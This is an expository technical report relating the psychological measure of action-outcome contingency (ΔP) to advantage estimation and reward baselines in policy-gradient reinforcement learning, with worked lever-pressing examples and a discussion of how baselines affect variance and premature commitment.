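# Advantage estimation and reward baselines as a computation of action-outcome contingency

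## Contingency in animal learning and advantage in reinforcement learning

Psychologists who study animal learning and computer scientists who write learning programs both need a measure of how much an action affects a reward. Psychologists use contingency, the degree to which an outcome depends on an action rather than just occurring near it in time. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and reward, the closest measure is the advantage. This is the average reward from an action minus the average reward from the program's overall behaviour in the same situation. Many learning programs, including some that train large language models, change their behaviour in proportion to an estimate of the advantage. Contingency and advantage look similar, but establishing how closely they match takes both algebra and experiment.

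### Contiguity, contingency and ΔP

A hungry rat is in a box with a lever. Some presses deliver a food pellet, and the dispenser also drops occasional pellets when the rat has not pressed. Contiguity means that food follows a press closely in time. Contingency means that food depends on pressing, so the rat would get less if it stopped. If the free pellets come often enough, pressing gains the rat nothing, even though food still follows presses as closely as before.

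The psychologist B. F. Skinner produced the best-known case of contiguity without contingency. As Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) describe the experiment, Skinner gave pigeons five seconds' access to food every 15 seconds, whatever the birds were doing. Nearly every pigeon developed a stereotyped routine. Skinner explained the routines by the Law of Effect, the principle that a reward strengthens the response it follows. On his account, a bird tends to repeat whatever it was doing when the food appeared. If the next food comes before this tendency fades, it will probably coincide with the same response and strengthen it further. Skinner called such a coincidence a "contingency", in quotation marks, but in this report's terms it is only contiguity.

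Measuring contingency requires counting what happens when the animal does *not* act, but when a rat is alone with a lever, there is no obvious unit for counting inaction. A common solution is to divide the session into short bins. Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) did this in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, with people who could press a space bar for small sums of money. They divided each two-minute block into 120 one-second bins, which the participants could not see. The program paid out with one probability if a bin contained a press and with another if it did not. Only the first press in a bin counted.

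Here is what 120 such bins might look like for the rat (the counts are made up):

| | Food | No food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| No press | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The probability of the outcome given the action, P(O|A), is 24/40 = 0.6. The probability of the outcome without the action, P(O|¬A), is 24/80 = 0.3. The standard measure of contingency is the difference between them:

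ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|¬A) = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3

Food was twice as likely in bins where the rat pressed the lever as in bins where it didn't. The equal pellet counts alone, 24 with a press and 24 without, would not show this difference, because the rat pressed in only a third of the bins.

If the experimenter now adds free pellets until food arrives in 48 of the 80 bins without a press, P(O|¬A) rises to 0.6 and ΔP falls to zero. The rat still finds food after 24 of its 40 presses, but its total rises from 48 pellets to 72. Psychologists call this manipulation contingency degradation. It is useful because it makes reward more plentiful without changing contiguity. An animal should press less if its pressing tracks contingency, but has no reason to slow down if only the pairing of press and food, or the amount of food, matters.

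ΔP can also be negative. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a condition in which reward came with probability 0.6 after a response and 0.9 without one. ΔP was −0.3, so each response lowered the chance of a reward.

ΔP can take different values for the same behaviour depending on the bin length the researcher chooses. Some theorists therefore prefer the rate correlation, which measures whether periods with more responses also have more outcomes.

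### Schedules, devaluation and habit

Outside such binned tasks, experimenters usually arrange rewards by a schedule. A ratio schedule delivers a reward after a number of responses. In its variable form, each response has the same chance of being rewarded, however long ago the last reward came. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, compare this form to foraging from a source that does not run down. An interval schedule rewards the first response after some time has passed, like a flower that refills with nectar. Pressing twice as often brings twice as much food on a ratio schedule, but on an interval schedule, pressing faster than the food becomes available adds almost nothing. The longer the animal waits between presses on an interval schedule, the more likely the next press is to be rewarded.

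A rat that presses steadily on either schedule may or may not have learned what the press produces. The usual test is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters lower the value of an outcome after training and then check, without further reward, whether the action declines. Perez and Dickinson illustrate it with a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused that kind. When they returned the lever, they delivered no pellets. Rats with an aversion to the pellet they had earned pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free one. The rats could not have learned during this test that pressing produced a pellet they now disliked, so the difference must have come from their having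 learned in training which pellet depended on the lever.

Psychologists call this kind of behaviour goal-directed. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) defines an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive both to changes in its causal relation to its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. A habit is a response that the situation triggers. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021), the animal has associated the response with the surrounding stimuli and makes it without its goal in mind, so a rat acting from habit will keep pressing a lever for a pellet that it would refuse to eat.

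Extended training can turn goal-directed actions into habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press for flavoured liquid food on an interval schedule. Some mice had two days on the final version of the schedule and others had seven. Each mouse was then tested on two days, for ten minutes without rewards. Before one test it could drink its fill of the flavour it had earned in training, and before the other it could drink its fill of a different flavour. The mice with two days on the final schedule pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour, while those with seven pressed about equally in both tests.

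The classification is less reliable than this suggests. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that researchers usually diagnose a habit from the absence of an effect, and a confused or forgetful animal would show no effect either. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, add that a devaluation that is too weak can make goal-directed actions look like habits. In people, the shift to habit with practice has been hard to reproduce. Molinero and colleagues credit only one devaluation study, from 2009, with finding it. These problems do not affect the definition of contingency, but they are a reason not to conclude too much from any single failure to adjust.

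### Policy, baseline and advantage

Suppose a program takes the rat's place at the lever. In each bin it either presses or does not, and it receives a reward r of 1 if food arrives and 0 if not. The program's policy π is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Its expected reward is the average it would collect per bin over many bins if the policy stayed fixed. If it presses with probability 1/3, as the rat did, and food comes with the probabilities in the table, its expected reward is (1/3 × 0.6) + (2/3 × 0.3) = 0.4 per bin, which agrees with the rat's 48 pellets in 120 bins.

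To learn, the program needs something adjustable inside the policy. A softmax policy keeps a number for each action, a preference, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its preference. With two actions only the difference between the preferences matters. Call that difference θ, and call the probability of pressing p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

When θ is zero the program presses half the time; raising θ makes it press more. A policy gradient method is a learning rule that moves parameters such as θ in the direction that raises expected reward. The classic one is REINFORCE, which comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. For the program at the lever, it changes θ after every bin as follows:

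change in θ = α × (r − b) × (y − p)

Here α is the step size, a small positive number that sets how far one experience can move the policy. The reward just received is r, and b is the baseline, which the rule subtracts from r. The choice y is 1 for a press and 0 for no press. The last factor, y − p, is the score, the derivative of the log-probability of the action taken. Its sign and size give the direction and strength of the change in θ that makes the same action more likely next time. After a press the score is 1 − p, which is positive. After a bin without a press it is −p, because making "no press" more likely means lowering θ. Williams wrote the rule for networks of simple units and also multiplied by each unit's input, but the situation at the lever is always the same, so that factor can be set to 1.

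REINFORCE is an acronym for the formula "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline, and "characteristic eligibility" was Williams's term for the score.

Suppose p is 1/3, the step size is 0.1 and the baseline is 0.4. If the program presses and food arrives, θ changes by 0.1 × 0.6 × 2/3 = +0.04, and the probability of pressing rises from 0.333 to about 0.342. If food arrives in a bin where the program does not press, θ changes by 0.1 × 0.6 × (−1/3) = −0.02, and pressing becomes slightly less likely. Free food therefore enters the calculation as a reward for whatever the program was doing instead of pressing.

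Williams allowed almost any baseline b, with the main condition that it must not depend on the action just taken. Williams proved that under this condition the average update never points towards lower expected reward. A natural choice for b is the expected reward under the policy. With this baseline, according to Santana's (2025) textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, an action that does better than expected becomes more likely, and the policy does not change when the reward matches the expectation.

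The baseline predates REINFORCE and goes back to Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, where it appeared as "reinforcement comparison". The method keeps a running estimate of reward from past experience and learns from the difference between the reward received and that estimate. According to Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton tested the idea by experiment and proposed subtracting the average reward, but gave no analytical reason for that choice. When Williams wrote in 1992, most people in the field believed that reinforcement comparison improved performance, but the theory still gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

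The word "advantage" arrived by a different road. Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, a technical report for the US Air Force, proposed an algorithm that stores a value for each situation and an advantage for each action in it. As Harmon, Baird and Klopf (1994), in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, explain, this advantage compared an action with the one currently considered best, so the best action scored zero and everything else came out negative. The usual definition today has a different point of comparison. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) writes it as

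A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on, and V(s) is the expected total reward from simply following the policy in s. Sutton (1999) and co-authors brought the two lines of work together by showing that a program can estimate the policy gradient from experience with the help of an approximate advantage function. The link to the baseline is short. If b equals V(s), then r − b is, on average, the advantage of whichever action the program took, at least in a task like the lever, where each reward depends only on the latest choice.

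In the lever example, pressing brings an average reward of 0.6 and the policy averages 0.4, so the advantage of pressing is 0.2. The advantage of not pressing is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. ΔP, from the same table, was 0.3 because it compares pressing with not pressing rather than with the policy's average, which already includes the presses.

There is also reason to doubt that a rule like REINFORCE has anything to do with contingency, because a single update uses only one action and the reward that came after it. Whenever food follows a press and the baseline is below 1, pressing becomes more likely, whether or not the press produced the food. With the baseline at zero, reward strengthens whatever preceded it and a bin without reward changes nothing, which is close to the Law of Effect and to Skinner's account of the pigeons. Free food in bins without a press makes pressing less likely, and the size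 of this effect depends on how often such bins occur. Over many updates, does a learner of this kind respond only to contingency, or also to how often reward arrives?

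## The case where advantage equals ΔP up to a scale factor

When a task has one situation, two actions and a reward that either comes or does not, and each reward depends only on the action just taken, the advantage is ΔP multiplied by a number that depends only on the policy. The lever task meets these conditions, so on average only contingency affects the program's learning.

### Two actions and a yes-or-no reward

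Let π be the probability that the policy takes action A, which the lever example called p. The reward is 1 if the outcome O arrives and 0 if it does not, so the average reward from an action is the probability of the outcome after it. Q(A) is P(O|A), and Q(¬A) is P(O|¬A). The policy's expected reward mixes the two in proportion to how often it takes each action:

V = π P(O|A) + (1 − π) P(O|¬A)

Subtracting V from Q(A) gives the advantage of A:

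P(O|A) − π P(O|A) − (1 − π) P(O|¬A)

= (1 − π) P(O|A) − (1 − π) P(O|¬A)

= (1 − π) ΔP

For ¬A, the same subtraction gives:

P(O|¬A) − π P(O|A) − (1 − π) P(O|¬A)

= π P(O|¬A) − π P(O|A)

= −π ΔP

The difference between the two advantages is ΔP, and each advantage is smaller in magnitude than ΔP. *Direct Advantage Estimation* works through the case in which one action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0, so ΔP is 1 and the advantages are 1 − π and −π.

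Those two numbers are also the scores of the two actions in REINFORCE, so the advantage of either action is ΔP times its score. The rule multiplies by the score once more when it changes θ, which for this policy is the log-odds of A, the logarithm of π/(1 − π). With V as the baseline, the expected change in θ, before multiplying by the step size, is

π × (1 − π)ΔP × (1 − π) + (1 − π) × (−πΔP) × (−π) = π(1 − π)ΔP

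This expression depends on the two reward probabilities only through their difference. The table shows the results for P(O|A) = 0.6 and P(O|¬A) = 0.2, then for two changes to the rewards. The first adds free food to the bins without a press until ΔP is zero, and the second adds 1 to every reward, whatever the program did.

| Mean reward after A and after ¬A | π | V | Advantage of A | Advantage of ¬A | Expected change in θ |
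|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.100 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.04 | −0.36 | 0.036 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 (free food) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 (free food) | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 and 1.2 (1 added) | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.100 |
| 1.6 and 1.2 (1 added) | 0.9 | 1.56 | 0.04 | −0.36 | 0.036 |

The contingency is 0.4 in the first two rows, but the advantage of A is five times larger for the policy that presses half the time than for the one that presses 90% of the time. One can therefore infer little about contingency from an advantage without knowing the policy.

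The free food raises the income of the program with π = 0.5 from 0.40 to 0.60 pellets per bin and reduces its expected change in θ to zero. The expected change is zero rather than negative, so a program that already presses in nine bins out of ten has no average tendency to press less. If each press took effort worth 0.05 of a pellet, pressing would bring a net average of 0.55 pellets, compared with 0.60 for not pressing, and the program would gradually stop pressing.

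Adding 1 to every reward changes none of the advantages, because V and each action's mean reward rise by the same amount. Counting each pellet as 2 instead of 1 would double every advantage but leave ΔP at 0.4. The identity with ΔP holds only when the rewards are 1 and 0. For other rewards, the difference between the two actions' mean rewards takes the place of ΔP.

### Covariance, slope and natural gradient

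The expected REINFORCE update, π(1 − π)ΔP, is the covariance of action and reward. If the action y is coded as 1 for A and 0 for ¬A, its average is π, so the score y − π is the action's deviation from its average. Likewise, r − V is the reward's deviation from its average. The expected update is the average product of these two deviations, which is the definition of covariance. Any other fixed baseline gives the same expected update because the score averages zero.

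The variance of y, its average squared deviation, is π(1 − π). Dividing the covariance by this variance leaves ΔP:

Cov(y, r) / Var(y) = π(1 − π)ΔP / π(1 − π) = ΔP

This ratio is also the slope of the regression line that predicts the reward from the action. Because y takes only two values, the line passes through the mean reward at each, which is 0.2 at y = 0 and 0.6 at y = 1.

Some policy-gradient methods carry out this division as they learn. Raising θ by 0.1 increases the probability of pressing by about 0.025 when π is 0.5, but by only about 0.009 when π is 0.9. The natural gradient corrects for this difference by dividing the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to θ. For the two-action policy, the Fisher information is π(1 − π), so the natural gradient equals ΔP whatever the policy.

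*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2023) gives a version that learns from one action at a time. The program keeps a separate preference for each action. After each choice, it divides the reward by the probability of the chosen action, multiplies the result by the step size, and adds it to that action's preference. At π = 0.9, a pellet in a bin with no press is multiplied by ten, which makes up for how rarely the program doesn't press. On average, each preference rises by the step size times its action's mean reward, which is 0.6 for pressing and 0.2 for not pressing, so the gap between them widens by 0.4 times the step size. This holds only on average, and individual updates can be very large because the reward is divided by a small probability.

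### More than two actions

With two actions, "not A" means the other action, but with more than two there is no such obvious comparison. *Direct Advantage Estimation* compares an action with what "would have happened normally", meaning under the current policy. It defines an action's causal effect on a quantity as the quantity's average after that action minus its overall average in the same situation. If the quantity is total reward, this effect is the advantage.

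With more than two actions, the same algebra holds if P(O|¬A) is the average over all the other actions, each weighted by how often the policy takes it. The advantage of an action is then one minus the probability of taking it, multiplied by the difference between its mean reward and this weighted average. Suau (2025) published a form of this identity in *Breaking Habits*.

The weights depend on how often the learner takes each action. Suppose the box also has a chain, and food follows a press with probability 0.6, a pull of the chain with probability 0.5 and resting with probability 0.1. Two programs each press in half of the time bins. In the remaining bins, one mostly pulls the chain and the other mostly rests.

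| | Chain-puller | Idler |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of press, pull, rest | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
| P(O\|no press) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| ΔP of pressing | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| V | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Advantage of pressing | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Advantage of pulling | −0.01 | 0.11 |

The box is the same for both programs, but the contingency of pressing is more than twice as large for the idler. The advantage of pulling is negative for the chain-puller and positive for the idler, so on average the chain-puller will pull less and the idler will pull more, even though pulling is equally rewarding for both.

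The same ambiguity arises whenever a psychologist measures how often a rat is rewarded without pressing a lever, since the rat is always doing something else. It causes no trouble if all the alternatives have the same chance of reward. In the space-bar task of Vaghi and colleagues, for instance, the chance of money in a time bin without a press did not depend on what else the person was doing. If the alternatives differ in their chance of reward, ΔP depends on both the action and what the animal or person does the rest of the time.

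Comparing actions in pairs removes this dependence on habit. Under the natural gradient, the preference for each action still rises, on average, by that action's mean reward, so the gap between the preferences for pressing and pulling grows at a rate of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for both programs.

### Causal power

ΔP is not the only measure of how strongly an outcome depends on an action. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, argued that people use ΔP to infer the unobservable power of a cause to produce its effect.

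A third factor can make ΔP positive even when the suspected cause has no effect. In Cheng's example, someone notices that mothers who breast-feed are more often absent-minded than mothers who do not. ΔP is positive, but breast-feeding mothers may also lose more sleep, and lost sleep could explain the difference. Cheng says the best protection is to manipulate the suspected cause so that other causes are equally common with and without it. A program at the lever does this automatically because it chooses at random, with probabilities set by its policy, so nothing else in the box can correlate with its presses except by chance. *Direct Advantage Estimation* relies on a similar condition when it treats the advantage as a causal effect. The learner must observe everything relevant about the situation.

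Random choice does not solve the other problem, which Cheng illustrates with an allergy test. A doctor scratched a patient's back and put a different food on each scratch. Hives broke out at every spot, and also on scratches with no food. ΔP was zero for every food, but the doctor could not conclude that the foods were harmless, because scratching alone produced hives everywhere.

Cheng's alternative, causal power, is the probability that a cause would produce the effect if no other cause were at work. Call it c. Suppose the action produces the outcome with probability c, and background causes produce it independently with probability P(O|¬A). After the action, the outcome fails to appear only if both fail to produce it:

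1 − P(O|A) = (1 − c) × (1 − P(O|¬A))

Solving for c gives

c = ΔP / (1 − P(O|¬A))

Glymour (1998), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, identified the assumption behind this formula as a noisy-OR gate, a standard part of the networks statisticians use to represent causes. In a noisy-OR gate, each cause can produce the effect on its own, but does so only some of the time.

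In the lever example, where the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, causal power is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, causal power is still 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, but ΔP is 0.1 instead of 0.4. Free food can turn the first pair into the second. If the dispenser drops an extra pellet with probability 0.75 in every bin, whether or not the rat presses, three-quarters of the bins that would have been empty now contain food. The share of empty bins therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.1 after a press and from 0.8 to 0.2 otherwise. The lever works as well as before, but ΔP falls because many of the pellets it delivers now land in bins that would have had food anyway.

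That calculation counts a bin as rewarded or not, however many pellets it holds. If the reward were the number of pellets, the free food would add 0.75 to the mean reward of both actions, and the difference between the actions would stay at 0.4, as it did when every reward rose by 1. So the same dispenser setting can reduce the program's advantages by three-quarters or leave them unchanged, depending on whether a second pellet in a bin counts.

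ΔP is more useful than causal power to a learner trying to collect reward, because it gives the extra reward from pressing under present conditions. If the probability of a pellet is 0.9 with a press and 0.8 without one, a press is worth only a tenth of a pellet. Causal power would be more useful if the free food were about to stop. A press would then be worth 0.4 of a pellet again, and a program that had learned only from its recent advantages would have to discover this by further trial.

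People's causal judgements follow neither ΔP nor causal power closely. In *Structure and strength in causal induction*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) illustrate the difference between the two measures with two imaginary experiments on whether a chemical makes mice express a gene. In the first, 30 of 60 untreated mice and 36 of 60 injected mice express it. In the second, 54 of 60 untreated mice and all 60 injected mice do. ΔP is 0.1 in both experiments, but causal power is 0.2 in the first and 1 in the second, where the injection seems to have worked on every mouse it could have affected.

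Griffiths and Tenenbaum also compared both measures with ratings that Buehner and Cheng had collected in 1997 from people who saw 15 combinations of probabilities, one case at a time. The correlation with the average ratings was 0.889 for ΔP and 0.881 for causal power. When the effect was equally likely with and without the cause, people rated the cause higher the more common the effect was, which neither measure predicts. Other experiments have found the same pattern, which psychologists call the frequency illusion. A learner that followed ΔP would not show it, because ΔP is zero in all of these cases.

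### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

ΔP also appears at the end of a much older learning process. Rescorla and Wagner published their rule in 1972 to explain Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue such as a tone predicts an outcome such as a shock. Each cue has a weight, and the sum of the weights of all the cues present is the animal's prediction. After each trial the rule changes those weights in proportion to the prediction error:

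change in weight = α × (r − sum of the weights of the cues present)

Cues that appear together share one error, so they compete. *Trial Order Affects Cue Interaction in Contingency Judgment* (Chapman, 1991) describes an experiment in which Chapman and Robbins (1990) asked people to judge how well the prices of invented stocks predicted a rise in an invented market. Participants first learned that the market rose when one stock rose but not when another did. Each stock then rose together with a new one, and the market rose every time. People judged the new stock less predictive if its partner was already a good predictor. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the same result, because when the partner already predicts the rise, little error is left to change the new stock's weight.

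To apply the rule to the lever, treat the box itself as a cue that is always present and the press as a cue that is sometimes present. In bins without a press, only the weight of the box contributes to the prediction, and the errors average zero when that weight equals P(O|¬A). In bins with a press, the errors average zero when the two weights add up to P(O|A). The weight of the press must then be

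P(O|A) − P(O|¬A) = ΔP

When P(O|A) is 0.6 and P(O|¬A) is 0.2, the weight of the box settles at 0.2 and the weight of the press at 0.4. If free food then raises P(O|¬A) to 0.6, the weight of the box starts to climb. With the box at 0.3 and the press still at 0.4, the rule predicts 0.7 for a bin with a press, but food comes with probability 0.6. The errors in those bins therefore average below zero and pull the weight of the press down. The weights finally settle at 0.6 for the box and zero for the press, so the whole prediction comes from the context.

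Griffiths and Tenenbaum trace this result to several papers, including Chapman and Robbins (1990). Cheng derived a version for many cues, which holds if each larger combination of cues contains the smaller ones, as the box with a press contains the box alone. *Equilibria of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Danks, 2003) analyses more generally where the weights settle. According to *Dynamical Causal Learning*, by Danks, Griffiths and Tenenbaum, the rule converges to ΔP, computed with the other causes held constant, exactly when that quantity has a single well-defined value.

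Cheng's derivation also assumes that the rule learns equally fast from food and from its absence, an assumption many psychologists do not make. If food changed the weights twice as much as its absence, the weight for the press in the lever example would settle at about 0.42 instead of 0.4. The result also depends on how the rule combines the weights into a prediction. Danks and colleagues showed that replacing the sum of the weights with a noisy-OR gate makes a version of the rule settle at causal power, for a single cause against a constant background. Yuille (2004) proved in *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters* that one generalised form of the rule can learn either ΔP or causal power.

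Reward frequency does affect a cue's weight before the weights settle. Danks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people judged, after every five cases, whether camouflage made a tank more or less likely to be destroyed. When camouflage made no difference but most tanks were destroyed, people at first rated camouflage as a cause of destruction, then lowered their ratings towards zero. The Rescorla-Wagner rule produces a similar curve. All its weights start at zero, so early outcomes add weight to whatever cues are present, and this extra weight disappears only as the background comes to predict the outcome by itself.

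The rule subtracts the box's weight from the reward, as it would a baseline, but the weight settles at P(O|¬A) rather than V. P(O|¬A) is 0.2 however often the animal presses. V includes the rewards that follow presses, so it is 0.40 at π = 0.5 and 0.56 at π = 0.9. Subtracting 0.2 from the mean reward of each action gives 0.4 for pressing and zero for not pressing, while subtracting V gives the two advantages, one positive and one negative.

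Regression explains how both can lead to ΔP. Chapman notes that the Rescorla-Wagner rule reduces squared prediction error and so approaches the solution of a linear regression. In a regression of reward on action, the slope is ΔP whether presses and other bins are coded 1 and 0 or by their scores, 1 − π and −π. The constant term is P(O|¬A), the weight of the box, with the first coding and V with the second.

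A Rescorla-Wagner learner's weight for the press eventually settles at this slope, ΔP, and its learning then stops on average. REINFORCE doesn't store ΔP but uses it to set how fast θ moves on average, so even a small contingency will keep pushing the program towards always pressing if the contingency never changes.

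## What subtracting a baseline changes, on average and in single updates

A fixed baseline doesn't change REINFORCE's average update, but it can greatly change single updates. Without a baseline, free food strengthens whatever the program was doing when the food arrived, and under some learning rules a run of such coincidences can stop the program's behaviour from ever changing again.

### Two ways to remove the frequency of reward

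Many learning rules multiply the reward, less a baseline, by some other quantity. In REINFORCE that quantity is the score. Call it e, write R for the reward, and let E[·] stand for the average over many bins while the policy stays fixed. If the baseline b does not depend on the action just taken, the average update, before multiplying by the step size, is

E[(R − b)e] = E[Re] − bE[e]

The covariance of R and e is E[Re] − E[R]E[e]. Substituting for E[Re] gives

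E[(R − b)e] = Cov(R, e) + (E[R] − b)E[e]

Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the covariance unchanged. The mean reward E[R] appears only in the second term, which is zero if e averages to zero or if the baseline equals E[R].

The score averages zero. For the program at the lever, the average is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. Weaver and Tao prove this in general. An action's score is the derivative of its probability, divided by that probability. Averaging multiplies each score by its action's probability, which cancels the division and leaves the sum of the derivatives. Since the probabilities always sum to 1, their derivatives sum to zero.

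A cruder rule might use y itself, which is 1 after a press and 0 otherwise, so only presses would change the tendency to press. The table gives the average update under both rules for a program that presses in half the bins.

| Multiplier and baseline | Food in 0.6 of bins with a press, 0.2 of the rest | Food in 0.6 of all bins |
|---|---|---|
| e = y, no baseline | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| e = y, b = mean reward | 0.10 | 0 |
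| e = y − p, no baseline | 0.10 | 0 |
| e = y − p, b = mean reward | 0.10 | 0 |

Without a baseline, the crude rule only counts rewarded presses, so it gives the same result whether or not pressing affects reward. Subtracting a baseline from either the press or the reward makes the average update depend only on contingency.

The score averages zero only if it is computed for the policy that chose the actions. If a program presses in half the bins but computes its scores as though it pressed with probability 0.6, the scores average 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Without a baseline, plentiful free food would gradually reduce its pressing. Programs that learn from the choices of an older policy have to correct for this, and the clipping of updates in language-model training can also move the average away from zero.

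### When every action earns the same

Suppose the dispenser drops one pellet in every bin, whatever the program does. With no baseline, REINFORCE raises θ by the step size times 1 − p after a press and lowers it by the step size times p after a bin without a press. Both changes make the action just taken more likely. They cancel on average because the rarer action produces the larger change, but they need not cancel over the particular sequence of choices in a single run.

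Here is one such sequence, with a step size of 1 to make the changes easy to see:

| Bin | Choice | p before | Change in θ, no baseline | p after | Change in θ, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press | 0.500 | +0.500 | 0.622 | 0 |
| 2 | Press | 0.622 | +0.378 | 0.706 | 0 |
| 3 | No press | 0.706 | −0.706 | 0.543 | 0 |
| 4 | Press | 0.543 | +0.457 | 0.652 | 0 |
| 5 | Press | 0.652 | +0.348 | 0.726 | 0 |
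| 6 | Press | 0.726 | +0.274 | 0.777 | 0 |

After six bins, the program without a baseline presses 78% of the time, although pressing doesn't increase its reward. With the opposite choices, it would have ended up pressing 22% of the time. With a baseline of 1, the reward minus the baseline is zero in every bin, so the program stays at 50% whatever it chooses.

The preference in the table can change. At p = 0.99, another press would raise θ by 0.01, while a bin without a press would lower it by 0.99. Over a long run θ moves up and down, but because most of its changes are small near the extremes, the program strongly favors one action or the other most of the time.

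The updates are exactly zero only because the food is certain. If food came in 60% of bins at random, the right baseline would be 0.6, and the program would multiply the score by 0.4 in bins with food and by −0.6 in bins without. Its preference would still wander, but less. At p = 0.5, the baseline reduces the average squared update from 0.15 to 0.06.

In a standard textbook test where actions do differ, the program chooses 1,000 times among ten actions whose mean rewards scatter around 4 instead of zero, with random variation in each reward. If the baseline is a running average of the rewards, the extra 4 makes no difference to learning, because the average rises with the rewards. Without a baseline, the program chooses the best action much less often, because nearly every reward is a large positive number and strengthens whichever action came before it.

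### Variance and premature commitment

The usual explanation for such results is that a baseline reduces variance, the scatter of single updates around their average. The mean reward is not quite the best baseline for this. According to Weaver and Tao, Dayan showed in 1990 that with two actions, variance is lowest when the baseline weights each action's mean reward by the probability of the other action. For a program that presses in 90% of bins, with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.2, this baseline is (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.24, whereas the mean reward is 0.56. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, derived the lowest-variance baseline for more general tasks. They constructed examples where it was far better than the expected reward, but found that the two usually reduced variance about equally well.

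A baseline also has effects that variance does not explain. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave a program three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a strong initial preference for the worst one. The program used a natural-gradient rule, which divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. They compared two baselines that produce updates with exactly the same variance, one 0.5 above the lowest-variance baseline and the other 0.5 below it.

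With the lower baseline, the program soon chose one action almost every time, and in some of the 15 runs this was the action worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run ended at the best action, though sometimes more slowly. Every run with the expected reward as the baseline also ended there.

When the baseline is low, the reward minus the baseline is positive for almost any action, so choosing an action makes the program more likely to choose it again, even if it is a poor one. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. When the baseline is high, the difference is negative for most actions, so the program becomes less likely to repeat them and keeps trying others.

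In a task with just two actions, worth 1 and 0, a natural-gradient program with a fixed step size and a fixed baseline below zero has been proved capable of settling on the worthless action forever. If the baseline is −1, the worthless action counts as a reward of 1 each time it is chosen. In simulations with this baseline, the program was run 100 times at each of three step sizes. It settled on the worthless action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

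The program can get trapped choosing the worthless action. Suppose the step size is 1 and bad luck has reduced the probability of the better action to 0.047. Each time the program picks the worthless action, that probability falls further, to 0.017, then 0.006, and so on. These probabilities shrink so fast that they add up to only about 0.07, so the program has about a 93% chance of never choosing the better action again.

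The natural gradient matters here because it makes larger updates than ordinary REINFORCE when one action is almost certain to be chosen. Chung and colleagues proved that an ordinary policy gradient converges on the better action in this two-action task, but in their simulations the policy could still be stuck near the worse action for a long time.

Lower variance can even be harmful. In the task with three actions, Chung and colleagues proved that the lowest-variance baseline leaves some chance of settling on a worse action forever. With any baseline between the best and second-best rewards, every update makes the best action more likely, which avoids this problem even though the updates can have higher variance. Chung and colleagues also tested baselines in a simulated building with four rooms, where goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 were near the start and one worth 1 was in the furthest room. Programs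 with lower baselines narrowed their behaviour sooner and tended to collect less reward. When the baseline was set 1 below the lowest-variance baseline, the program got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit.

A learner can estimate its own expected reward V, even though it does not know in advance which numbers lie between the best and second-best rewards. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that a natural-gradient program with V as its baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1. After t updates, its average shortfall in reward is at most proportional to 1/t. Without a baseline, and when all the mean rewards are positive, the same kind of program has some chance of settling permanently on a worse action.

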